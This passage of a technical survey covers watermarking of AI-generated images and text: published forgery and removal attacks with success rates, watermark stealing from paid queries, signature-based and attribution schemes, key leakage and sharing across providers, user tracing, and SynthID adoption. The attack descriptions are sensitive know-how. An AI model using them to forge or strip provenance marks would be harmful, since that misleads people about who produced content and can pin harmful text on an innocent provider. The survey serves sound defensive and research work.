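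In *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024) forged marks using a single marked image and a model unrelated to the provider's. One attack transferred the mark to an existing picture, and the other generated a new picture that carried it. The attacker's model was always Stable Diffusion 2.1. The table gives the share of forgeries that the detector accepted when set to a false-alarm rate of one in a million for Gaussian Shading and one in a hundred for Tree-Ring.

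| Provider's model | Gaussian Shading, existing picture | Gaussian Shading, new picture | Tree-Ring, existing picture | Tree-Ring, new picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 2.1 Anime | 100% | 98.3% | 100% | 89.6% |
| SDXL | 100% | 99.5% | 99% | 96.8% |
| PixArt-Σ | 96% | 93.4% | 84% | 87.5% |
| FLUX.1 | 95% | 65.6% | 23% | 12.8% |

Every accepted Gaussian Shading forgery was also traced to the intended victim among 100,000 users. The figures for existing pictures come from the strongest setting, which altered them most. At a milder setting, where Müller and colleagues considered the visible change acceptable by one measure, the Gaussian Shading rate on FLUX.1 was 86%. The attacks worked better when the two models' image encoders behaved alike, which helps explain the lower rates on FLUX.1.

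Tree-Ring never had an undetectability proof, but Gaussian Shading has one if the key or nonce changes with every image. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) adopts the settings of Müller and colleagues for a wider group of schemes and reports that they used a fresh key and message each time. Their forgeries so succeeded in a configuration that the proof covers. Müller and colleagues left the pseudorandom-code watermark out of their main experiments, but they think their attack exploits the same principle there.

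The proof did help against another attack, which averages 5,000 marked images to extract whatever they have in common. The attack forged Tree-Ring marks at least 90% of the time but never forged Gaussian Shading marks, because those images used fresh keys and so shared no pattern. Undetectability prevented the attacker from learning a general rule for making marks, but not from copying one mark.

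A stricter threshold would not solve the problem. The forgeries matched the original mark about as well as genuinely watermarked images did after ordinary noise or compression, so a detector that rejected the forgeries would also reject many genuine images that people had shared.

Tamim, Toufique and Islam (2026), in *Forging Tree-Ring*, reproduced the new-picture attack on SDXL with free cloud GPUs in under six minutes per image. The detector accepted five of six forgeries and none of six clean images. Five successes in six trials are compatible with any true success rate from about 36% to nearly 100%, so the reproduction mainly confirms that the attack works on cheap hardware.

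### Learning a text watermark from queries

*Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) tested whether an outsider could learn the marking rule of a text watermark. The attacker collected 30,000 marked answers for $42 at the prices of the time, without access to the detector or to unmarked answers from the same model. It then used its own model to write as many forgeries as it liked. A forgery counted as successful only if GPT-4 rated the text at least 6.5 out of 10 and a detector with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand identified it as watermarked.

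Forgery using a stolen watermarking rule succeeded 54% to 97% of the time across five schemes. The success rate averaged about 82% against a variant of the Kirchenbauer scheme that researchers had considered safe. The attack worked equally well for harmful requests that the provider's own model refused, so a forger could falsely attribute harmful text to the provider. The stolen rule also made marks easier to remove. On long texts, a standard paraphrasing tool alone removed at most 3% of the Kirchenbauer variant's marks, but with the stolen rule it removed 76% to 90%.

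None of the five schemes had an undetectability proof, since all of them raise the probability of some words. The attack looks for words that are more common in marked text than in ordinary text, and an undetectable scheme leaves no such difference that an efficient observer could find. Schemes that guarantee only single-output preservation lack this protection. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) continues this line of attack with 10,000 marked texts, deliberately fewer than earlier attacks used.

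### What counts as a correct attribution

If someone changes one word of a watermarked answer to make it defamatory, a robust detector still attributes the answer to the model. No threshold on the number of changed words can separate that edit from a corrected typo, because both change a single word.

*Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (Song and Shahabi, 2025) first defines which texts a detector should attribute to the provider, using a hypothetical ledger of every prompt and response. A selection rule decides which passages of the responses count as the provider's, and a closeness rule decides how much editing a passage may undergo and still count. A text is attributable if it is close enough to a selected passage. A watermark is "faithful" if no efficient adversary, even with access to the marked model and the detector, can find a text that the detector misclassifies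 under this definition, except with negligible probability. The detector can make two kinds of error: it can accept a text that is not attributable, which is a false positive and includes forgeries, or reject an attributable text, which is a failure of robustness.

The selection rule is needed because a user can ask a chatbot to copy out a page of *The Hobbit*, which puts the page in the ledger even though the provider has no claim to it. Song and Shahabi therefore require that a text chosen in advance almost never become attributable, however the adversary prompts the model. In practice, the rule must exclude passages that the model was very likely to produce.

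An adversary watching an answer appear could pause it one bit before a passage qualifies, guess that bit and submit the completed passage. Half the time the guess is right, and the ledger's result for that passage changes from no to yes once the model outputs the bit. A detector with a fixed key gives the same result both times, so it must be wrong once. Song and Shahabi avoid this timing problem by releasing text, and allowing queries, only in whole blocks.

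Real providers can't simply keep the ledger, because it would store private conversations and some customers pay for a service that retains nothing. The watermark key is meant to replace the ledger. Ideal pseudorandom codes make this work for a model that outputs uniformly random bits, but not for realistic language models. If the model gives each bit a 70% chance of being 1, marked text differs from its codeword in about 20% of places. Suppose the detector accepts any text that differs from a codeword in up to 30% of places. A text that differs from the codeword in a different 30% of places passes, although it differs from the marked answer in half its bits, as an unrelated text would.

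The ledger definition requires an explicit closeness rule but does not specify one. It also leaves out the prompt, so a correctly attributed text can still be used to support a false accusation. *Let Watermarks Speak* (Bai, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot's genuine advice on cooking a steak, presented as its answer to someone whose pet has died.

Bai's remedy is to embed hashes of the prompt and of the text written so far in the answer. The provider can then check an alleged prompt against the embedded hash. An edited passage still carries the mark but no longer matches its hash, so the detector can show that the text came from the model and that someone has changed it. It can't determine whether the change matters, because correcting a typo and inserting a libel both break the match.

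### Signing the text

A digital signature ties a mark to particular content. The holder of a secret key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but not create one. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, hide such a signature in the text that follows the signed passage:

1. The model writes an opening block in the ordinary way.
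2. The provider hashes the block and signs the hash.
3. It adds error correction to the signature and masks the result with a second hash of the block, so that the bits look random.
4. For each bit, or pair of bits, the model redrafts the next short block until the block's hash gives the right value.

The detector recomputes the hashes, recovers the signature and checks it with the public key. Fairoze and colleagues prove that anyone who gets a text accepted without copying a block-length passage from genuine output must have forged a signature. The proof assumes that the signature scheme is secure and the hash functions behave like random oracles. Undetectability also requires enough entropy in every block and holds only against people who lack the public key.

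The signature is 328 bits long, or 360 with error correction, and in the experiments, embedding it took about 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Robustness is weak because the theorem guarantees detection only if an unedited stretch twice the combined length of the signed block and its signature survives, or about 2,000 to 4,000 tokens.

The guarantee against forgery is also narrow, because the signature covers only the opening block, which was 16 or 32 characters long in the experiments. A forger could keep those characters and write a different continuation that carries the same signature, since embedding the bits requires only public information. The theorem does not rule this out, because the new text shares a block with genuine output. Fairoze and colleagues note that providers can choose the length of the overlap, and a useful deployment would have to sign far more text.

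Short blocks also weaken the undetectability proof. At 2 bits of entropy per token, a 16-character block holds perhaps 8 bits. The proof then guarantees only that a typical hash function comes within about 9 percentage points of splitting the possible continuations evenly, which is too loose to rule out a detectable bias.

### Signatures that tolerate edits

An ordinary signature fails if one character of the signed passage changes. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* replaces the ordinary hash with a property-preserving hash, whose digest can be used to test whether the original was close to a given string. The provider signs the digest of each block and hides the digest and signature in the next block, using an error-tolerant method such as a pseudorandom code. The verifier recovers both, checks the signature and compares the digest with the preceding block.

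A forger must either forge an ordinary signature on a new digest or break the property-preserving hash to attach an old digest to a distant text.

The construction also lets the verifier reconstruct the model's original wording from the digest and an edited block. If someone replaces one word to make the text libelous, the mark still verifies, but the verifier can show the original word next to the replacement and let a person judge. This handles the conflict between robustness and resistance to forgery better than any threshold could.

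The signatures need only standard assumptions: a secure ordinary signature scheme and a collision-resistant hash function. To hide them in text, the secret-key version also relies on a strong form of LPN, while the public-key version builds on the scheme of Fairoze and colleagues and tolerates only a share of errors that shrinks toward zero as blocks grow. Both versions measure closeness by counting substitutions at fixed positions, so an inserted word misaligns the rest of its block. The signatures also don't cover the final block.

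The length of the digest limits how much editing the scheme can tolerate. To let the verifier find every changed bit, the digest must be long enough to distinguish all the permitted patterns of change. If 5% of the bits may change, the digest must be about 29% as long as the block. But the next block cannot hide more bits than its entropy, which is 12% of its length at 2 bits of entropy per 17-bit token. Even with perfect hiding, the scheme could tolerate changes to only about 1.6% of the bits, or roughly 3% of the words if each replacement changes half of a word's bits. The paper reports no experiments.

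Counting changed bits is a poor measure of similarity between images, since a slight brightness adjustment changes nearly every pixel. Designers could compare summaries produced by a neural network, but attackers can find pictures that look different but have nearly the same summary. *Security, Privacy, and Provenance for Generative AI*, a Berkeley dissertation, concludes that a publicly detectable and robust image watermark is possible in principle, but that current machine learning cannot produce the summaries such a watermark needs.

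### Authorship without a secret

*Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a way to claim authorship of an image without a hidden mark. An author registers a public identifier. To make an image, the author feeds the prompt, the model settings and some random bits into a hash function keyed with that identifier, and uses the result as the seed for the latent. In a dispute, the author reveals these inputs. An adjudicator regenerates the original, measures its similarity to the contested picture and estimates how often a random seed would produce an image at least as similar. A judge might accept the claim if the estimate is below 2^(−50).

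Someone who wants to claim the picture under another identifier has to find inputs whose seed produces a very similar image. If the hash function behaves like a random oracle, no method is better than trial and error, and a million attempts would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of success.

The adjudicator cannot observe events with probability 2^(−50), so it generates about 8,000 images and extrapolates from their similarity scores. At 3 seconds per image, this takes about seven hours on one GPU. The extrapolation assumes that very high scores become rare at least exponentially fast. Lee and colleagues checked this only down to 2^(−17), a probability more than eight billion times larger than 2^(−50). At 2^(−17), the adjudicator's upper estimate erred on the safe side by a factor of 4 to 16.

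The method is robust because it compares whole images and has no hidden signal to erase. In tests on two models with noise, heavy compression and small geometric changes, the judge wrongly rejected one genuine claim, on an image compressed at JPEG quality 10. Regenerating the image with a diffusion model never defeated the test at the strictest threshold. But the geometric tests assumed the judge knew which transformation to reverse.

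The method works only when an author comes forward with saved inputs, so a platform can't use it to check whether an unknown picture is machine-made. It is also better at protecting credit than at assigning blame, because Alice's identifier is public and the method uses no secret. Mallory can generate an offensive picture under Alice's name and publish inputs that appear to prove Alice made it.

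## Leaked keys and keys shared between providers

In the security games, the attacker has everything except the key. In practice, a provider has to copy the key to every server that marks content and every server that checks it, and companies that want a common detector may have to share a key. If an attacker obtains any of these copies, the assumption behind the proofs no longer holds.

### What a thief can do

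Most of the schemes use the same key to add watermarks and to detect them. Someone who steals the key can therefore check for the watermark in everything the provider has marked with it, including outputs from years before the theft. In *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models*, Huang, Raffel and colleagues (2026) warn that anyone with broad access to detection could scan a person's public posts, work out which subjects that person uses AI for, and target them with phishing.

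The thief can also run the marking procedure on any other model, and the provider's detector will accept the results. After the theft, a mark is good evidence only for content that someone can show existed before it, for example with a dated archive copy. The quality guarantee still holds because the theorem limits any test that doesn't use the key. A leak therefore doesn't mean that earlier users got worse answers.

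Gaussian Shading with random nonces is a partial exception. A thief who has the key but not the provider's list of nonces doesn't know which keystreams to try, and the detector ignores marks made with nonces that aren't on the list. Storing the list apart from the key therefore gives a provider some protection. That protection is lost if the nonces come from a counter, because the thief can try 1, 2, 3 and so on.

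Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, measured how much attackers gain from different levels of access to a detector. The watermarks they tested included Aaronson's rule with a single key. They tried to remove the watermark from marked answers averaging 360 tokens and to forge it in human-written answers averaging 220 tokens. The detector had a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. An attacker who sees the score of every token is in roughly the same position as someone who has the key.

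| Attack | No detector | Yes-or-no detector | Score of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Removal by changing 10% of the words | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Forgery by changing 10% of the words | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |

The scores help attackers most when they make only small edits. Without them, rephrasing removed most marks, but changing a tenth of the words rarely did. A thief could do better than the forgery figures suggest, because these attackers had to start from existing human text. Someone who generates new text with the stolen key gets a mark as strong as the provider's own.

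### Changing keys without erasing them

Messaging apps limit the damage from a leak by changing keys often and erasing the old ones, so a thief who steals a phone today can't decrypt last year's messages. A watermark provider can change keys too, but it can't erase the old ones, because the detector needs them to recognise old content. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the same constraint on Google's image watermark. The detector has to keep recognising marked images already in circulation, so old versions of the mark accumulate, and newer versions may inherit their weaknesses.

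Rotation therefore limits a theft to one day's outputs only if the key is stolen from a server that generates content, which needs only the current day's key. Detection servers need every key, so a theft there exposes the outputs from every day. The provider can save storage by computing each day's key from a master key and the date, but then anyone who steals the master key can compute all the daily keys.

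Extra keys also raise the false-alarm rate, as extra nonces do in Gaussian Shading. If each test has a false-alarm rate of one in a million, testing a year of daily keys raises the total to as much as 3.65 in 10,000. To keep the total at one in a million, the provider must limit each test to about 2.7 in a billion. For a score that follows a bell curve, this raises the threshold from 4.75 to 5.83 standard deviations. The signal grows with the square root of the text's length, so reaching the new threshold takes about 50% more text. Ten years of daily keys would require about 70% more text than a single key.

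The amount of computation grows faster, since ten years of daily keys means 3,650 tests for every text. A trustworthy date would narrow the search, but anyone who wants to mislead the detector can change a file's date.

### Designs that limit the damage

A provider can use different keys for marking and detection. In the LDPC code of Christ and Gunn, the matrix G and the pad z produce codewords, and the parity checks P recognise them. If the generating servers hold only G and z, a thief who breaks into one should still be unable to tell past marked outputs from unmarked ones. The modified version in *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* also tolerates errors chosen by someone with this encoding key. But the thief can forge marks, because the key is enough to produce codewords. At sizes that fit an image, Wang and colleagues showed that detecting marks from G is feasible, so the thief could also identify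 past outputs.

Permuted codes keep the watermark robust even against someone who has the detection key. An LDPC code is vulnerable to such a person because its checks reveal which bits matter most. Suppose a code has 16,384 positions and 16,000 checks of three positions each, and the codeword starts without errors. Under the basic rule, the detector stops reporting a mark once about 41% of the checks fail. Random flips must change about 22% of the bits to reach that point. Someone who knows the checks can choose flips that each break about three of them, and so needs to change only about 13%.

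The decoder for a permuted code corrects every pattern of errors up to a fixed limit, so even an attacker who knows the key can't defeat it without exceeding that limit. Christ, Golowich and colleagues prove this even for attackers with unlimited computing power. They acknowledge that anyone with the key can still tell codewords from random strings, and that the key may allow forgery. They also don't know how to build a version with a public encoding key.

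Huang and colleagues limit what each detection key can do. A classifier assigns every output an attribute, such as its subject. The provider then uses a constrained PRF, whose owner can hand out keys that work only on inputs meeting a chosen condition. The PRF's value for an attribute controls access to the pseudorandom code for outputs with that attribute. In their example, a conference gives each area chair a key that detects marks only in submissions from the chair's field.

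If one of these keys leaks, marks in other fields stay undetectable. Within the field, the leak is as damaging as with an ordinary shared key, and it also permits forgery, because the underlying code uses one key for both encoding and decoding. A leak of the master key exposes every field. The scheme also needs a classifier that almost always assigns the same attribute to different answers to one prompt and almost never changes its decision after small malicious edits. The definitions allow only a negligible failure rate, far lower than current classifiers can guarantee.

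| What leaks | Past marks still hidden? | Removal guarantee still holds? | Forgery still hard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key for marking and detection | No | Usually not | No |
| Encoding key of an LDPC code | In theory, but not at image size | Yes, for the modified code | No |
| Key of a permuted code | No | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Limited key in an attribute-based scheme | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
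| Public key of a signature-based mark | No | Yes, but it is weak | Yes |

None of these designs is robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once, and Milis and colleagues observe that no cryptographic scheme yet is.

### Publishing half of the mark

Their own proposal is a statistical compromise with no proof of unforgeability. The sampler picks one of two keys at random for each token. The provider publishes a detector for one key and keeps the other secret. On untampered text, the two keys' scores should be about equal. An attacker who uses the public detector to remove or add a mark changes only the public score, and the resulting imbalance reveals the tampering.

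To measure the imbalance, the provider adds up the differences between the two scores at each token. It then randomly flips the signs of these differences many times and counts how often the total is at least as large. A text that fails the main watermark test and has an unusually low public score has probably had its mark removed. If a text passes with an unusually high public score, someone has probably forged the mark. If the provider runs both tests, each with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, it may wrongly flag up to two unmarked texts in a thousand.

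In the experiments, the strongest forgery attack using the public detector succeeded on almost all the human texts, but the tampering test caught most of the forgeries. The public detector helped attackers remove the watermark only when they made few edits, since rephrasing already worked without it.

Splitting the mark weakens the signal. Only half the tokens carry the public mark, so its score rises half as far above the average for unmarked text, and the public detector needs about four times as much text as a detector for an undivided mark. The provider can combine both scores and needs only about twice as much. The watermark is also no longer undetectable, because anyone can run the public detector. The tampering test stops working if the private key leaks too.

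### Several providers, one key or many

A teacher checking whether an essay is machine-made does not care which company's model wrote it. Providers could serve such users with one detector for all their models, using either a separate key for each provider or one key they all share.

If providers use independent keys, their watermarks stay undetectable. A hybrid argument replaces the watermarked models with ordinary ones, one provider at a time. Each replacement adds at most the attacker's advantage against that provider, so the bound on the total advantage grows in proportion to the number of providers. If no attacker has an advantage above 2^(−80) against any one provider, then the advantage against 190 providers together, as many as signed the EU's Code of Practice, stays below 2^(−72).

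The detector has to test every key, and each additional key raises the chance of a false alarm. If each key has a false alarm rate of one in a million, testing 190 providers, each with its own key, wrongly flags up to 1.9 in 10,000 unmarked texts. If they all change keys daily, there are 69,350 keys to test after a year, and the detector could wrongly flag almost 7% of unmarked texts unless it raised its thresholds.

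Sharing a key can also be safe, as long as every output gets fresh pseudorandomness. If all the providers use one cipher key with random 96-bit nonces, the proof applies as if they were a single large provider. Across 180 billion outputs, the chance that any nonce repeats is about 2 in 10 million. But checking an image for a Gaussian Shading watermark would mean trying every nonce used, which requires generating about 370 terabytes of keystream per image, so a pseudorandom code would suit the providers better.

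The 2023 text scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir is also safe when companies share a key, because its long seeds are as unlikely to repeat across companies as within one.

If two image providers share a key and both count their nonces up from zero, the tenth image from one has the same keystream as the tenth from the other, with the same consequences as reusing a nonce within one service. The providers can avoid this by using separate ranges of nonces.

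The problem is harder to fix when seeds come from the last few words. Suppose that after the same words, one company's model gives "grey" a probability of 0.7 and "overcast" 0.3, and another's gives each 0.5. With separate keys, the models choose the same word half the time. If they share a key, both use Aaronson's rule, and compute their random numbers from the same words in the same way, they agree 80% of the time, because the first model picks "grey" whenever the second does. Over a hundred different contexts, an observer with access to both services but not the key would see about 80 matches, six standard deviations above the 50 expected by chance.

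### Which provider made it?

Even when a common key leaves the marks undetectable, the detector can't identify which provider produced an output, because all the providers draw their codewords or keystreams from the same distribution. They could agree to embed a company number, but every company holds the key and can write any number. A provider could mark an embarrassing picture as a competitor's, and the competitor could deny its own pictures by blaming the others. With independent keys, a provider can't make new marks under another's key, though it can still copy a mark from an existing image.

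Embedding a digital signature would settle the question, because each company would sign with a key that only it has. But the 328-bit signature of Fairoze and colleagues would not fit in the partner version of Google's image watermark, which holds 136 bits.

Sharing a key also makes a leak more likely, and a single leak exposes the outputs of every company that uses the key. If each company has a 1% chance of a leak in a given year, a key shared by four companies has about a 4% chance of leaking that year, and a key shared by 190 has about an 85% chance.

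### Tracing one user among millions

A provider that wants to trace text to individual users faces a similar problem. It could give each user a separate key, but it would then have to test each text against every key. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach) cites a 2024 report that ChatGPT had more than 180 million monthly users. At a false-alarm rate of one in a million per key, every unmarked essay would match about 180 users' keys.

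Their scheme needs only two keys for each bit of a user's number, one for 0 and one for 1. 28-bit numbers are enough to identify 180 million people, so the scheme needs 56 keys. The model writes in blocks, each with enough entropy to carry a mark. For each block, it picks one of the 28 bit positions at random and marks the block with the key for the user's bit in that position. The detector tests all 56 keys and reads the user's number from the ones it finds. By a union bound, the false-alarm rate is at most 56 in a million. The watermark stays undetectable if the underlying scheme is, because a proof can replace each marked block with an ordinary one.

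A single block is enough to show that the text is machine-made, but tracing takes many more. The positions come up at random, so a 99% chance of covering all 28 requires about 220 blocks. At roughly 950 tokens per block, a realistic length for the 2023 text scheme, that is about 210,000 tokens, the length of a long novel. The blocks can come from many responses, so the method works better on several months of a scammer's messages than on a student's essay.

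Colluding users can also mislead a simple version of the scheme. If users 0110 and 0011 combine their texts, the detector finds both keys for the second and fourth bits. Under the published rule, it reads a 0 whenever it finds the 0 key, so it returns 0010, which may be another user's number. Cohen and colleagues prevent this with fingerprinting codes, which film distributors can use to trace leaked review copies. These codes give users longer numbers, chosen so that any mixture still identifies at least one of the people who made it and nobody else. The amount of text required grows slightly faster than the square of the number of colluders.

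The same idea could help providers share a detector. To embed its own number, a provider needs only one key from each pair. If a trusted organisation kept all the keys and gave each provider only its own set, no provider could write another's number from scratch. With 8-bit numbers, 16 keys would cover up to 256 providers. Providers could still pool their keys or copy each other's marked passages. Two providers whose numbers have the same bit in some position could also detect that part of each other's marks.

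### Two marks in one output

People often pass content through more than one model, for example by having one company's chatbot rewrite another's draft. *Lost in Overlap* (2024) argues that two watermarks applied in turn to the same text produce a new, entangled distribution, which may not resemble the one either detector is built to recognize. *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, warns that a stronger mark can hide a weaker one and that someone could use this to erase a mark deliberately.

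If the second company's mark is undetectable and its key is independent of the first company's, rewriting a text with the second company's marked model can't damage the first mark noticeably more than rewriting it with the same model unmarked. Otherwise, the first company's detector could efficiently distinguish the second company's marked output from ordinary output. Rewriting still damages the first mark, with or without the second mark, because the words the second model chooses don't reflect the first company's key.

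Marks added to finished images interfere with each other less, since each makes small changes to many pixels. *Made to Measure* (2026) tested three such systems, VINE, TrustMark and VideoSeal, on 100 images, applying every pair and all three together, in every order. All the marks remained readable on all 100 images. Nobody edited the images afterwards, so the test doesn't show whether several marks survive compression or cropping as well as one does.

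Agarwal, Asnani and Collomosse (2026), in *Signpost Watermarking*, call this coexistence a lucky accident, because nobody trained these systems to work together. They found it in video too, and also trained marks specifically to coexist. One use would be a "signpost", a shared mark indicating that another company's mark is present. Providers could then keep separate keys for their main marks, and a checker would know when to look for them.

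### SynthID and its partners

The largest shared system in use is Google's SynthID. According to Gowal and colleagues, its image watermark uses one neural network to add the mark to a finished image and another to detect it. They chose this design so that one mark could cover all of Google's current and future image generators. They call the approach "inherently lossy" because it always changes the picture, and they rely on human raters to check that the change is invisible. Because the image watermark is not a keyed sampler, the IND$-CPA proofs do not apply to it, and neither do the results about independent keys and random nonces. SynthID-Text works differently, by replacing a sampler's random numbers.

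SynthID's image system also has different secrets to protect: its networks and any keys used to encode the payload, the message inside the mark. Anyone who obtains the detecting network can compute small changes to an image that prevent the network from detecting the mark. Gowal and colleagues also warn that releasing one version may help attackers against similar versions that remain private, a risk much like that of reusing a key. To prevent forgery, they suggest accepting an image only if it has the right payload and matches a stored record of something the provider generated.

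Adoption has spread quickly. NVIDIA was the first outside partner, marking videos from its Cosmos model, according to Google's *SynthID Detector* (2025). OpenAI began marking images in May 2026 and audio in July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). An October update extended OpenAI's provenance work to text in the EU but did not name the method. InfoQ (2026) also lists Kakao and ElevenLabs as adopters.

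Google opened its detector to the public on 6 October 2026. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* states that Apple will follow soon. The portal's FAQ describes only two results, "detected" and "not detected", but for video and audio the detector also shows which segments carry a mark. Google limits the number of checks per day and bans automated bulk checking, which makes it harder to use the detector to remove or forge marks.

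Google and OpenAI do not say in these announcements whether the companies share keys or networks, but their tools can tell the companies' marks apart. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, notes that Gemini detects only Google's marks and OpenAI's website only OpenAI's, while the portal detects those of Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao. A screenshot on Google DeepMind's page also shows a video attributed to Google AI.

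Separate networks or keys would explain this, but so would one shared system with a different payload for each company. Gowal and colleagues describe such a shared system for services with outside customers, but their paper predates OpenAI's adoption and doesn't establish what the partners use now. In a shared system, a partner that runs the marking network itself and can choose any payload could imitate another company's mark. If Google adds the marks and sets the payloads, partners can't do that, but they have to trust Google.

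More is public about keys for text. Anthropic says another company's watermarked model would have a different key from Claude's. Google said on its developer forum that people who run the open-source version of SynthID-Text on their own models manage their own keys. However, the theft of one key could still affect several companies' services. On its help page, Anthropic lists watermarked Claude output from Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as its own, but it doesn't explain where the marking keys are stored or whether the services share one.
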